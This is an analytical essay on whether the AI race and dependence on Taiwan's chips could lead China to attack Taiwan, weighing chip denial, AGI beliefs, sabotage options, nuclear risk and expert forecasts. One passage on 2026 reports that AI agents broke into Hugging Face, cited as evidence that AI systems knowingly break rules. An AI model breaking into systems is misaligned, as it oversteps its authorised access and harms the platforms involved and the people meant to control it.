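Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter most to Beijing, and they think Xi might hold back because of China's fragile economy and doubts about the PLA, among other reasons. Their warning applies only if Chinese leaders decide they are falling irrevocably behind in AI.

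Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) add in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than China's. If so, Beijing could gain from a war that left both countries with worse AI, provided the Americans lost more. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND, Karl Mueller similarly notes that a country losing the race might happily accept a loss to inflict a larger one, like a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen.

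A war over Taiwan would probably reduce the American supply of new chips more than the Chinese supply. China makes many of its own chips, in fabs that the war might not damage, while American companies get nearly all of theirs from TSMC. It is less clear that the war would do more harm to American AI as a whole. Chinese companies also use chips from Taiwan, both bought and smuggled, and a war would stop most of that trade. The United States would keep its existing data centres, TSMC's Arizona plants and whatever Intel could make, so a war might well narrow the American lead without ending it.

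The window is also weaker evidence about when Beijing might attack than it first seems. If Beijing gains most by cutting off the chip supply early, 2025 and 2026 were better years to do it than 2028 will be, yet Xi spent 2026 removing his top generals. The PLA's hope of improving is a reason to wait. And if American demand for chips grows as fast as Arizona's output, American dependence on Taiwan will barely shrink, so Beijing would have no deadline.

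### What a leader would have to believe

For chip denial to justify a war by itself, Xi or a successor would have to believe all of the following:

- AGI is coming soon.
- The country that gets it first will gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
- Losing new chips would stop the United States in time, despite the chips it has already installed.
- No cheaper method would work as well.
- The goal is worth a risk of nuclear war.

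Much weaker versions of these beliefs could sway a leader who was already close to attacking for political reasons. He would only need to see the damage to American AI as an added benefit. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are mostly worried about this kind of leader, while critics who call the idea of a war over chips absurd are usually arguing about a leader whose main motive is AI.

### Do Chinese leaders expect AGI soon?

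Public documents suggest that China's leaders are focused more on putting AI to use than on racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body of about two dozen people, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but the phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI of the kind that runs a chatbot. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi stressed practical applications and self-reliance in high-end chips and basic software. Four months later the State Council published its AI Plus plan, which aims for 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

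These goals make sense for a technology that spreads through the economy over many years. A government that expected AGI to transform the world by 2028 would have less reason to set an adoption target for 2030. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also see China focusing on uses such as robotics, and on research into alternatives to large language models. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

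In 2025, after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China, Chinese regulators pressed companies to avoid the chip. This is better evidence of how Beijing sees the AI race than its plans are, because it meant giving up useful chips. A leadership that thought the race would be over in three years would surely have wanted every good chip it could buy. Beijing acted as though it had more time than that and considered dependence on an American supplier the bigger danger.

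The evidence from 2026 is similar. In its new five-year plan, China describes the technological revolution as a change in its favour. In October, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

All of this evidence is public. Xi may hear something different in private, and his views could change quickly. Delaney expects China to track American labs closely through espionage, though knowing what a lab has built is much easier than predicting what it will lead to. Scepticism about AGI makes an early attack less likely, but it could also lead Beijing to notice the danger late and react in a hurry.

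### Would American AGI be decisive?

Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. A small lead could grow very fast once AI systems were doing the research themselves. American promises of restraint would not help much, since nobody could enforce them afterwards. Beijing might also fear that the Americans would lose control of the superintelligence, which would be just as bad for China.

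James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disagrees in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that even AGI could not make a country confident that it could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. The defender can move its weapons, hide them among decoys and cut them off from outside networks, and the attacker can never test the plan. A nuclear-armed China could therefore survive an American monopoly on AGI. In the same collection, Tristan Volpe and Jane Vaynman expect any lead to be short and its size uncertain, which would make a desperate gamble less attractive.

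Fearon makes an exception for "marginal territory valued for nationalist reasons", which he thinks AGI could help a country seize or defend even against a nuclear power. He says AGI might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AGI would mostly favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground to take territory and better targeting makes that deadlier.

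If he is right, American AGI could end any chance of taking Taiwan by force, though it would not threaten the party's survival at home. A Chinese general could fear losing that chance without believing in superintelligence. This fear also fits Fravel's finding that China has tended to use force when its position in a particular dispute was getting worse. In the rule for weighing motives, it would lower W, the value of waiting.

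Fearon does not draw this conclusion; it is an inference about what Beijing might come to think. It also holds only if the United States would use its AGI to defend Taiwan. Still, this is probably the most plausible way AI competition could lead China to decide sooner, because it connects the technology to a goal Beijing already has.

### The chips already in American data centres

If China cut off Taiwan, American labs could keep training models on the chips already in American data centres, and their researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of each chip.

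How much delay would that leave? Suppose that the stock of American chips doubles every year, and that better software also doubles what each chip can do. Effective computing power then grows fourfold a year. A complete loss of new chips would stop the growth in hardware but not in software, so effective power would only double. If AGI needs N times today's effective power, the time to reach it is

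log N / log g

where g is the yearly growth factor, 4 with new chips and 2 without. The growth rates are invented, and so is the idea that AGI arrives at one fixed level of computing power.

| Effective power still needed | Time with new chips | Time without | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 6 months | 1 year | 6 months |
| 4 times | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| 16 times | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |
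| 256 times | 4 years | 8 years | 4 years |

An attack on Taiwan would delay American AGI the most when AGI is furthest away, which is when Beijing has the least reason to panic. If American labs were six months from AGI and Chinese leaders knew it, a war would delay it by only another six months. Beijing is therefore unlikely to be very frightened when an attack would be very effective, which is a serious problem for the closing-window argument, at least where it relies on a sudden American breakthrough.

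The real delay could be shorter than in the table. Factories in Arizona would still make some chips, Washington could pool the computing power of several companies in one project, and AI systems could speed up the software research. The delay could also be longer if progress depends more on hardware than this example assumes.

Chips would also still matter after AGI arrived, because they limit how many copies of an AI can run. If the United States had AGI but few new chips, it could run fewer copies to do research and engineering than if TSMC were still supplying it. A blockade could therefore weaken the American advantage even after the United States had built AGI. Weakening that advantage is a better reason to cut the supply than preventing AGI.

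### Cheaper ways to slow American AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* is best known for the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which holds that any country making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, much as nuclear powers expect retaliation. If this is right, Beijing already has a way to slow American AI without invading Taiwan.

Delaney ranks the methods from mild to extreme: cyberattacks on data centres and training runs, untraceable sabotage such as paying criminals to cut cables, assassination of researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear weapons. An attack on Taiwan is not on the list. Delaney thinks that if China expected to be disempowered, there is about a 60% chance it would do enough to delay American AI by at least six months. Multiplying this by the 70% chance that China would expect to be disempowered gives about 42%. Even a serious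 danger of Chinese sabotage is therefore little reason to expect an invasion.

Beijing could also copy American AI instead of attacking Taiwan. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal what it could and put the technology to better use. An attack would then hurt China by slowing the research it hoped to copy. Delaney replies that a stolen model may not help much if China lacks the chips to run it.

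Even a leader who decided to target TSMC would have options short of war. Mueller includes chip foundries among the targets a country might hit with cyberattacks or covert sabotage to hold back a rival's AI.

None of these methods is sure to work. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed, and American data centres are numerous and far from China. Taiwan is close, and its most important fabs are few. Beijing might also think that blockading an island it claims is less provocative than blowing up facilities in Texas, though Washington would probably disagree.

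The best reply to the argument that Beijing has easier ways to slow American AI is that none of them would bring it closer to ruling Taiwan, so a leader who wants both can't rely on sabotage alone. But when he weighs a war, he should count only the delay it would cause beyond what sabotage could achieve. Suppose that slowing American AI is worth 10 points to Beijing and a war would achieve all 10, while sabotage would achieve 6 but have drawbacks worth 1 point, for a net gain of 5. Slowing American AI then adds only 5 points to the case for war.

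Those 5 points would count in full, however. The rule for weighing motives treated the gains from control as part of V, which Beijing receives only if it wins. Denial is different, because a failed invasion could wreck the fabs as thoroughly as a successful one. Call the extra gain from denial D. The condition for attacking becomes

pV + D − C > W

In the earlier example of a less damaging war, Beijing was 2 points short of attacking, so a D of 5 would change its decision. In the more damaging war, it was 20 points short, so the same D would make no difference. These values are invented, but they show why denial deserves more attention than the capture of working fabs, which added only 1 point in the same example.

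### The risk of nuclear war

Most writers on the subject end their analysis here. Delaney notes that nuclear deterrence has so far prevented any major direct war between nuclear-armed rivals. Beijing would be reckless to test that deterrence with an attack meant to cripple the American economy's most valuable industry.

Rendall and colleagues are sceptical of preventive war in general, but they think a government might still take the risk, most likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. The United States took such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling as desperate as Japan's did in 1941 if they expected a decisive loss.

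However, there is no obvious moment in AI competition when leaders would decide to attack. Photographs revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but the United States could add computing power gradually, and Delaney argues that Beijing might never see a single step alarming enough to justify an attack. A Taiwanese declaration of independence would be a much clearer trigger.

Any war over Taiwan would carry a risk of nuclear war, and if Beijing wanted the war mainly for political reasons, AI would add little to that risk. The nuclear danger is therefore a strong reason to doubt that Beijing would attack over chips alone, but a much weaker reason to doubt that chips could tip a decision that was already close.

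### RAND's work on preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied the general version of this question. They worked through three scenarios in which a country might use force to secure the benefits of AGI or deny them to a rival. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Four things matter in their framework, according to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic:

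- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, or that the rival will make intolerable demands once it is stronger

The risk of an attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to build it will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as most technologies do, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight.

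Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If the United States develops AGI first, as the closing-window argument assumes, it would be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than China would be to attack Taiwan to prevent it. One possible reason is that a country trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast of what AGI can do, which is less certain than what a country with AGI has already seen.

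Two of the four variables count against a Chinese attack on Taiwan, because cutting off its chips would work slowly and an attack could do China enormous harm. How large a shift in power Xi expects is uncertain. But the Chinese and American militaries have prepared for years to fight over Taiwan, and if Xi came to believe that war was inevitable, that belief could push him towards it, because he would have a reason to fight when war would hurt American AI most.

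Other authors differ, though less than their titles suggest. According to RAND's summary of *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues list preventive war as one way AI could lead to conflict, but think deterrence and crisis management will usually hold. Miles Brundage is more worried. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the dangerous part, so a faster and more open race might be safer.

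*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is further from Burdette and Demelash. In its game-theory model, two countries that race only once end up sabotaging each other, but adding shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control can create conditions for cooperation. The result supports the idea that rivals will interfere with each other's AI more than it supports the idea that they will fight over Taiwan, because sabotage in the model is not the same as an invasion.

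Some evidence suggests that beliefs about AGI change what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after the development of an AGI. Those who thought that the first country to have it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The exercises were about American policy, and people can be bolder in a simulation because they don't face the consequences. Still, the same reasoning would probably influence Chinese officials.

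The study recommends making AI infrastructure harder to cripple by using dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. For chips, the equivalent is building fabs outside Taiwan. That should eventually make an attack less tempting, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry about the years before the new fabs are finished.

### How a race could turn a crisis into a war

The AI race could make a war over Taiwan more likely even if Beijing never decides to attack to stop American AI. Rendall and colleagues claim that a race makes a Taiwan crisis more likely to become a war. They discuss this claim only briefly, but other parts of their article suggest how it could happen.

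AI capability is hard to measure. Satellites can photograph ships and missile silos, but they can't show how good a model is, and even its makers often misjudge it. Each side might therefore overestimate its chances in a fight. One side might also have hacked the other's systems beforehand, so that the victim entered a confrontation without knowing how weak it was. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide. A country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might be quick to fire, even if the fear was groundless.

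Suppose a Chinese coast guard ship sank a Taiwanese one during a blockade drill. The dispute would be about sovereignty, not AGI. But if Chinese commanders believed that American AI would soon make their missiles useless, they might be less willing to back down and wait for a better opportunity.

This claim is more modest than the closing-window argument and in some ways easier to accept, because it doesn't require Beijing to want a war or to know how many chips American labs have. It is also harder to test, since there hasn't been a serious Taiwan crisis in which both sides had AI of this kind. Some of the effects could also make war less likely. Fearon thinks that fear of hidden cyberattacks could make leaders less confident that any complicated operation would work, which would slightly favor peace.

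### Did Beijing react to the advances of 2026?

American AI advanced very quickly in 2026. In October, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of an intelligence explosion were arguably already visible, since AI coding agents had become crucial to building AI. They added that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived. If Chinese leaders believed that AGI was near and would be decisive, this progress should have frightened them.

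There is little sign that American progress in AI changed Beijing's behaviour towards Taiwan. Military pressure on the island eased compared with 2025, and the Taiwan Affairs Office kept responding to questions about chips by offering business. The PLA's autumn surge across the Western Pacific has no obvious link to an American AI release.

So American progress does not seem to lead promptly to more pressure on Taiwan. But 2026 was an imperfect test, because looser chip sales and a delayed arms package for Taiwan gave Beijing reasons to stay calm. Chinese labs also kept improving, so the gap that is supposed to frighten Beijing remained only some months. A year in which American models pulled far ahead while chip controls tightened would be a much harder test of the political-drivers view.

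The year's events may also have led Chinese leaders to doubt that the United States can control its AI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules. Mueller had already suggested that Beijing might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by a private company. A leader with that doubt might fear American AI more, or might think it would never become a reliable weapon.

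If Xi changed his mind, it could also take more than a year to show. He would have to accept the new assessment and give the PLA new orders, and he would have good reason to hide both. The quiet in 2026 is therefore decent evidence that he had not yet panicked, but weaker evidence about what he will think in 2028.

### If war comes before AGI matters

A war between the United States and China could easily start for reasons other than AI before either government takes AGI seriously, though discussions of AI and Taiwan often assume that such a war would be about AI. At the start of 2026, some prominent forecasters did not expect superintelligence until the 2030s, which left several years in which a war over sovereignty could start.

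Rapid progress since then has shortened that period but hasn't eliminated it. The argument depends on when leaders come to believe in AGI, which may be much later than when engineers do. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it.

A war over Taiwan would affect AI more than concerns about AI had contributed to starting it. China and the United States would both lose the island's chips, and it isn't clear which would fall further behind. Leaders might discover the importance of AI during the fighting. Mueller points out that either side could attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force concessions. Delaney adds that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish once the war had begun.

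Chips could also become part of a settlement. To end a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, Washington might offer looser export controls or access to better chipmaking technology, especially if American leaders still didn't think AGI was worth a war. Beijing would then have improved its position in the AI race through a blockade it had started for other reasons.

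## Could US AI policy change the risk by other routes, and by how much?

AI could change the risk of war even if Chinese leaders didn't consider AI when making decisions about Taiwan. They have to guess whether the United States would fight for Taiwan, and America's need for Taiwan's chips may affect whether it would. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* quotes a May 2026 judgement by the Economist Intelligence Unit that likely American intervention is the biggest deterrent to an invasion. If that's right, a change in Washington's commitment to Taiwan could change the risk of an invasion a good deal.

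### Why the race may matter more in Washington

Sherry Hsiao made the main argument for this route in September 2026, for the Council on Foreign Relations. Hsiao thinks the AI race is raising Taiwan's importance more for the United States than for China, because US dependence on Taiwan has grown with the US AI industry. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. AMD's rival Helios system relies on at least five Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first in-house AI chip.

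Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that the new American factories can make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, partly because they are short of workers and water.

Others draw a firmer conclusion about defending Taiwan. The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026), an opinion article published during the May 2026 summit, argued that a country trying to win the AI race can't let its main rival control the industry the race depends on. According to Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, former National Security Council official David Feith told a forum in Taipei that the US and Taiwan must improve deterrence together to protect their technological lifelines. In Stanford APARC's *Semiconductors as a Catalyst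 for U.S.-Taiwan Cooperation and Commitment*, the political scientists Kharis Templeman and Oriana Skylar Mastro similarly argue that working together on chips would deepen the American commitment to Taiwan and help deter threats to its democracy.

These are mostly arguments about what Washington should do, so they are weak evidence about what it would do. A rough comparison of two surveys suggests that the commitment has not grown along with the dependence. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 52 American specialists in late 2023, and 96% were at least moderately confident that the United States would fight if China invaded within five years. Kavanagh (2025) surveyed a different group of 51 American specialists in early 2025 for *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?* Few expected Washington to do nothing, but the rest were divided among those who expected it to send troops, those who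 expected only weapons and other aid, and those who thought either was likely.

By December 2025, 68% of the 79 experts in *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) agreed that China saw the United States as less committed to Taiwan than a year before. American AI companies bought more of Taiwan's chips throughout this period. The change of US president seems to have mattered more than the chip purchases, though perceived commitment might have fallen further without them. Hsiao also acknowledges that US policymakers may not yet have realised how closely the two issues are connected.

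### The advice not to fight for chips

Lyle Goldstein (2026), in *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that TSMC's investment in America could give the United States a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan, and so drag it into a war with a nuclear-armed and highly motivated China. He writes that the investment may come to look like a bribe, and that guarding TSMC's factories cannot justify American intervention.

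Goldstein belongs to Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. His colleague Christopher McCallion had given the same advice in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (2022), published two days before the first broad chip controls. McCallion argued that losing Taiwan's chips would hurt, but that a war with China would do far more damage than any shortage. He wanted Washington to ease tensions, reaffirm its One China policy and use the time to build up other sources of chips.

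Hsiao's argument is mainly about how American interests are changing, so it is compatible with Goldstein's, which is about how Washington should respond. Goldstein would have little reason to warn against fighting for chips if nobody in Washington were tempted to.

An invasion would probably stop Taiwan's fabs within days, so American forces arriving afterwards could not save the chip supply. The chips therefore give the United States a much stronger reason to prevent a war than to join one that has already begun. Chinese planners might conclude that America's interest in chips would matter less once an invasion started than American speeches suggest. But the fabs might survive a blockade, and the American navy could restore the supply by breaking it, so AI gives Washington a stronger reason to resist a blockade than an invasion.

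### What a firmer commitment might do

Suppose China would win 70% of the time if the United States stayed out and 30% of the time if it fought. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier examples. If Beijing puts the chance of American intervention at 50%, its chance of winning is 50%, which is 2 points short of the 52% at which it would attack in the earlier example of a less damaging war. If it raises its estimate of intervention to 60%, its chance of winning falls to 46%, 6 points short. If it lowers the estimate to 40%, its chance of winning rises to 54% and it attacks.

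A shift of ten percentage points in Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States would fight therefore has an effect of 4 points, compared with 1 point for the hope of capturing working fabs. The true effect would be larger, because fighting the United States would also do China more harm.

However, a public promise to defend Taiwan could backfire. Beijing might take it as proof that Washington means to keep the island separate permanently, which would lower the value of waiting. In this example, a drop of more than 4 points in that value would cancel the promise's benefit, and a drop of more than 6 would cause a war.

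Specialists have mostly doubted that a US promise to defend Taiwan would help. In August and September 2022, CSIS asked 64 of them how China would respond if the United States dropped strategic ambiguity and made such a promise. Only two thought the change would deter China from using force. About 64% expected Beijing to provoke a crisis and 31% expected a milder reaction, mostly diplomatic protests, but nobody expected an immediate invasion. They saw little benefit mainly because all 64 believed China already expected American troops to intervene if it attacked without provocation.

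That reason is weaker now. If Beijing has come to doubt the commitment, as most of the experts surveyed in December 2025 believed, a promise would give it more new information than it would have in 2022. But Beijing would find a promise from Trump harder to believe, because he has cast doubt on whether he would fight.

The reason the United States gives for promising to defend Taiwan could matter as much as the promise itself. Beijing already suspects that the United States uses Taiwan to hold China back, and a president who said that America must defend the island to win in AI would confirm that suspicion. Asia Society's *The Stakes* lists new security guarantees for Taiwan among the American moves that Beijing would find destabilising. McCallion argues that military build-ups could persuade Beijing that its chances will only get worse and that it should use force soon.

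China's past wars give this worry some support. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, says that under Mao, China entered both the Korean War and the 1962 war with India unprepared. The think tank thinks an immediate threat to China's security, real or perceived, triggered both wars. It expects Xi not to start a war over Taiwan in the coming years unless Taiwan crosses one of Beijing's red lines.

Washington could try to deter Beijing and reassure it at the same time. Most of the American and Taiwanese specialists in the 2023 survey thought the best mix was about 75% threats and 25% assurances. Hsiao's advice includes some reassurance, since it calls for Washington to make the business case for a stable Taiwan to Beijing as well as to Americans. Chips suit this approach fairly well, because an American government that mainly wants its chip supply to continue doesn't need Taiwan to declare independence,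 and can say so.

### What moving the fabs to Arizona would do

In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion for chipmaking and packaging in Arizona, according to China Money Network. Goldstein fears that this investment will tie the United States to Taiwan. A Brookings policy brief instead treats the growing American chip supply as a reason Washington could stay out of a war, citing industry estimates that the United States should be able to make about 30% of the most advanced chips by 2032. The brief recommends that the United States state openly that it would not send forces to fight for Taiwan, and includes faster reshoring among five steps to prepare for that.

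Both effects are possible, at different times. While the Arizona plants still need engineers, parts and packaging from Taiwan, a war would idle them, so each new plant gives the United States more to lose. Once they can run without Taiwan, Washington has less to lose by abandoning the island. That second stage may come later than the fabs' planned dates, because American companies depend on more than TSMC's factories. Nvidia's 150 Taiwanese suppliers would also have to move or be replaced.

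If Beijing expects American interest in Taiwan to fade in the 2030s, it has a reason to wait. This counts against the closing-window argument, that Beijing has a reason to attack before the Arizona fabs are finished. That argument fits a leader who wants above all to cripple American AI. The evidence about Beijing's motives makes it much more plausible that its leader wants Taiwan for political reasons and fears the US Navy, and such a leader would wait. Reshoring may therefore delay some of the risk until the 2030s more than it raises the risk this decade.

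The size of the effect depends on how much of the American commitment rests on chips, which may be rather little. Kavanagh asked specialists to write down the most important reason for using force to save Taiwan, and a large majority answered that losing the island would end American military dominance in the region. The Trump administration's 2025 National Security Strategy, which the Brookings brief quotes, mentions Taiwan's dominance in chips but says the island matters "mostly because Taiwan provides direct access to the Second Island Chain", a line of islands that runs through Guam. Building fabs in Arizona would not change Taiwan's military value.

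Still, the commitment looks less settled than it has for decades. Five authors wrote commissioned papers on Taiwan policy for a series that included the nonintervention brief. According to Brookings (2026), none of them wanted to leave American policy as it was, and neither did the experts who discussed the papers in workshops. The authors were answering set prompts, so their papers overstate the appetite for change. But a secondary consideration such as chips is more likely to affect a policy that is open to revision.

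### Taiwan in the trade talks

Chip policy could also weaken American support for Taiwan through trade talks. China answered the September 2025 blacklist rule with rare-earth controls that could have seriously harmed American industry if Beijing had not suspended them. This threat gave Washington a reason to want a deal, and a government that wants a deal may avoid upsetting Beijing about Taiwan.

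Lin and colleagues list signs of this from 2025 in their account of the December survey. The Pentagon cancelled a meeting with Taiwan's defence minister in June. In July the administration reportedly refused to let Lai stop over in New York, and it reportedly turned down a military aid package of about $400 million before Trump met Xi in October. Some observers thought Washington was protecting the trade talks. But it approved a record arms sale after the trade deal, so the restraint may have been temporary.

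In the same survey, 77% of respondents thought Beijing believed it could get at least minor American concessions on Taiwan, and 24% thought it expected major ones. That belief could make war less likely in the short run, because a government that hopes to win something by bargaining has a reason to wait. It could make war more likely later if Beijing came to believe the Americans wouldn't fight, or if the concessions it was waiting for never came. These talks cover tariffs and soybeans as well as chip controls, so AI policy would account for only part of either effect.

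### What specialists and forecasters expect

Since 2022, several groups have asked specialists how likely a war is, and forecasting sites have collected probabilities from their users. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, of strategists in general, not just Taiwan specialists. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a long-running question titled *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes another forecast.

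| Source and date | People | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, August–September 2022 | 64 | Amphibious invasion in the next ten years | 63% possible, 27% unlikely, 8% likely |
| The same | 64 | Deliberate escalation short of invasion, such as a blockade, in the next ten years | 52% likely or very likely, 44% possible |
| Lin and colleagues, November–December 2023 | 52 American, 35 Taiwanese | Violent blockade in the next five years, if Beijing wanted to force unification at once | About 80% likely or very likely |
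| Kavanagh, early 2025 | 51 | Military invasion in the next five years | About 85% unlikely or very unlikely |
| Aylward and colleagues, November–December 2025 | 447 | China will try to take Taiwan by force in the next ten years | 70% agree |
| Lin and colleagues, December 2025 | 79 | Risk of a US–China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years, compared with a year ago | 41% higher, 35% unchanged, 24% lower |
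| RAND Forecasting Initiative, November 2025 | Not given | PLA invades, blockades or attacks the main island in the next six months | 1% |
| casens, November 2025 | 886 | Full-scale invasion by 2028 | 10% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | 90 | Full-scale blockade before 2030; before 2035 | 40%; 70% |

Differences in the questions explain much of the gap between the 85% of one group who thought an invasion unlikely and the 70% of another who expected China to use force. The first question covered only an invasion within five years, while the second covered any attempt to take Taiwan by force within ten. The respondents also differed. The Atlantic Council's 70% is up from 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that, which suggests growing worry among strategists but not necessarily growing danger.

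Another survey is even harder to interpret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Takeaways From CFR’s 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment* reports that experts gave a crisis across the Taiwan Strait in 2026 at least a 50% chance. But they gave the same rating to 28 of the 30 dangers on the list, and a crisis can fall well short of an invasion.

The probabilities are more useful for estimating the size of the risk. RAND's forecast implies about a 2% chance per year of any attack on the main island. The Metaculus forecast implies a 3% to 5% chance per year of an invasion alone, depending on whether "by 2028" includes 2028. In late April 2026, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave an invasion by the end of 2026 a 7.5% chance, according to The Sharp Take's *Will China Invade Taiwan?* (2026). Betting prices for unlikely events are often too high, because few people want to tie up their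 money for months to earn a small return by betting against them.

None of the reported questions from these surveys and forecasts is about whether chips, export controls or AI change the risk. The closest of the 25 questions in Kavanagh's full list is about how much China would gain economically from seizing Taiwan, and almost 80% of respondents said the gain would be low to moderate. Aylward and colleagues asked about AI separately from Taiwan, and 58% of respondents expected AGI by 2036.

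This silence is weak evidence of what specialists believe, because nobody asked them. Kavanagh also left out people who work narrowly on economics or technology, who would be the most likely to bring up chips. There is slight evidence from Metaculus, where users can propose factors that affect a forecast. For the invasion question, they had listed new Chinese landing barges, Xi's possible re-election and Taiwanese domestic politics, all of which fit the political-drivers view.

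A conditional forecast would be more informative. In one on Metaculus, 19 forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 10% if China disavows force and 41% if it doesn't. Someone could pose a similar question about tighter chip controls. But the difference between two conditional forecasts doesn't always reflect the condition's effect. If China disavowed force, it would probably have already decided against a war, and Washington is more likely to tighten chip controls when relations with China are bad for other reasons.

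### How small yearly risks add up

Without such a forecast, the best that anyone can do is see what different assumptions imply. If the risk of war is the same every year and equal to r, the chance of at least one war in ten years is

1 − (1 − r)^10

The table starts from a yearly risk of 2% and changes it by a twentieth or a quarter of its value, so a rise of a twentieth takes it to 2.1%. All of these inputs are invented, though 2% is close to RAND's forecast.

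| Effect of AI policy on the yearly risk | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by a quarter | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| Lowers it by a twentieth | 1.9% | 17.5% |
| None | 2.0% | 18.3% |
| Raises it by a twentieth | 2.1% | 19.1% |
| Raises it by a quarter | 2.5% | 22.4% |

A 2% yearly risk of war gives about an 18% chance over ten years. If AI policy raised the yearly risk by a twentieth, to 2.1%, the ten-year chance would be about 19%, and if it raised it by a quarter, to 2.5%, about 22%.

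These proportions may be easier to judge across many possible wars. If AI policy raises the risk of war by a quarter, one war in five would not have happened without that policy. If it raises the risk by a twentieth, the same is true of one war in 21, and the political-drivers view can still be right about the other 20.

The size of the effect also depends on the starting risk. If the risk is 0.2% a year, raising it by a quarter would increase the ten-year risk from about 2.0% to 2.5%. If it is 5% a year, the same proportional rise would increase the ten-year risk from about 40% to 48%.

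How much a small increase in risk matters also depends on how bad the war would be. Bloomberg Economics, cited by the Lowy Institute, has estimated that a war over Taiwan could cost the world $10 trillion. On that estimate, the rise from 18.3% to 19.1% has an expected cost of about $80 billion, and the rise to 22.4% about $400 billion. Neither figure includes deaths, which the Brookings brief says would probably number in the tens or hundreds of thousands for each country that fought. Export controls or a national AI project might have benefits that outweigh these losses, but their supporters would need to make that comparison.

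The effect is therefore negligible only if AI policy decides far fewer than one war in 20, the starting risk is so low that even a large proportional change adds little, or the effects that raise the risk roughly cancel out those that lower it. The last condition is the hardest to defend for AI policy as a whole, because Washington can choose the parts separately. For instance, it can tighten chip controls without promising to defend Taiwan, and then there may be no stronger American commitment to offset the controls' effect.
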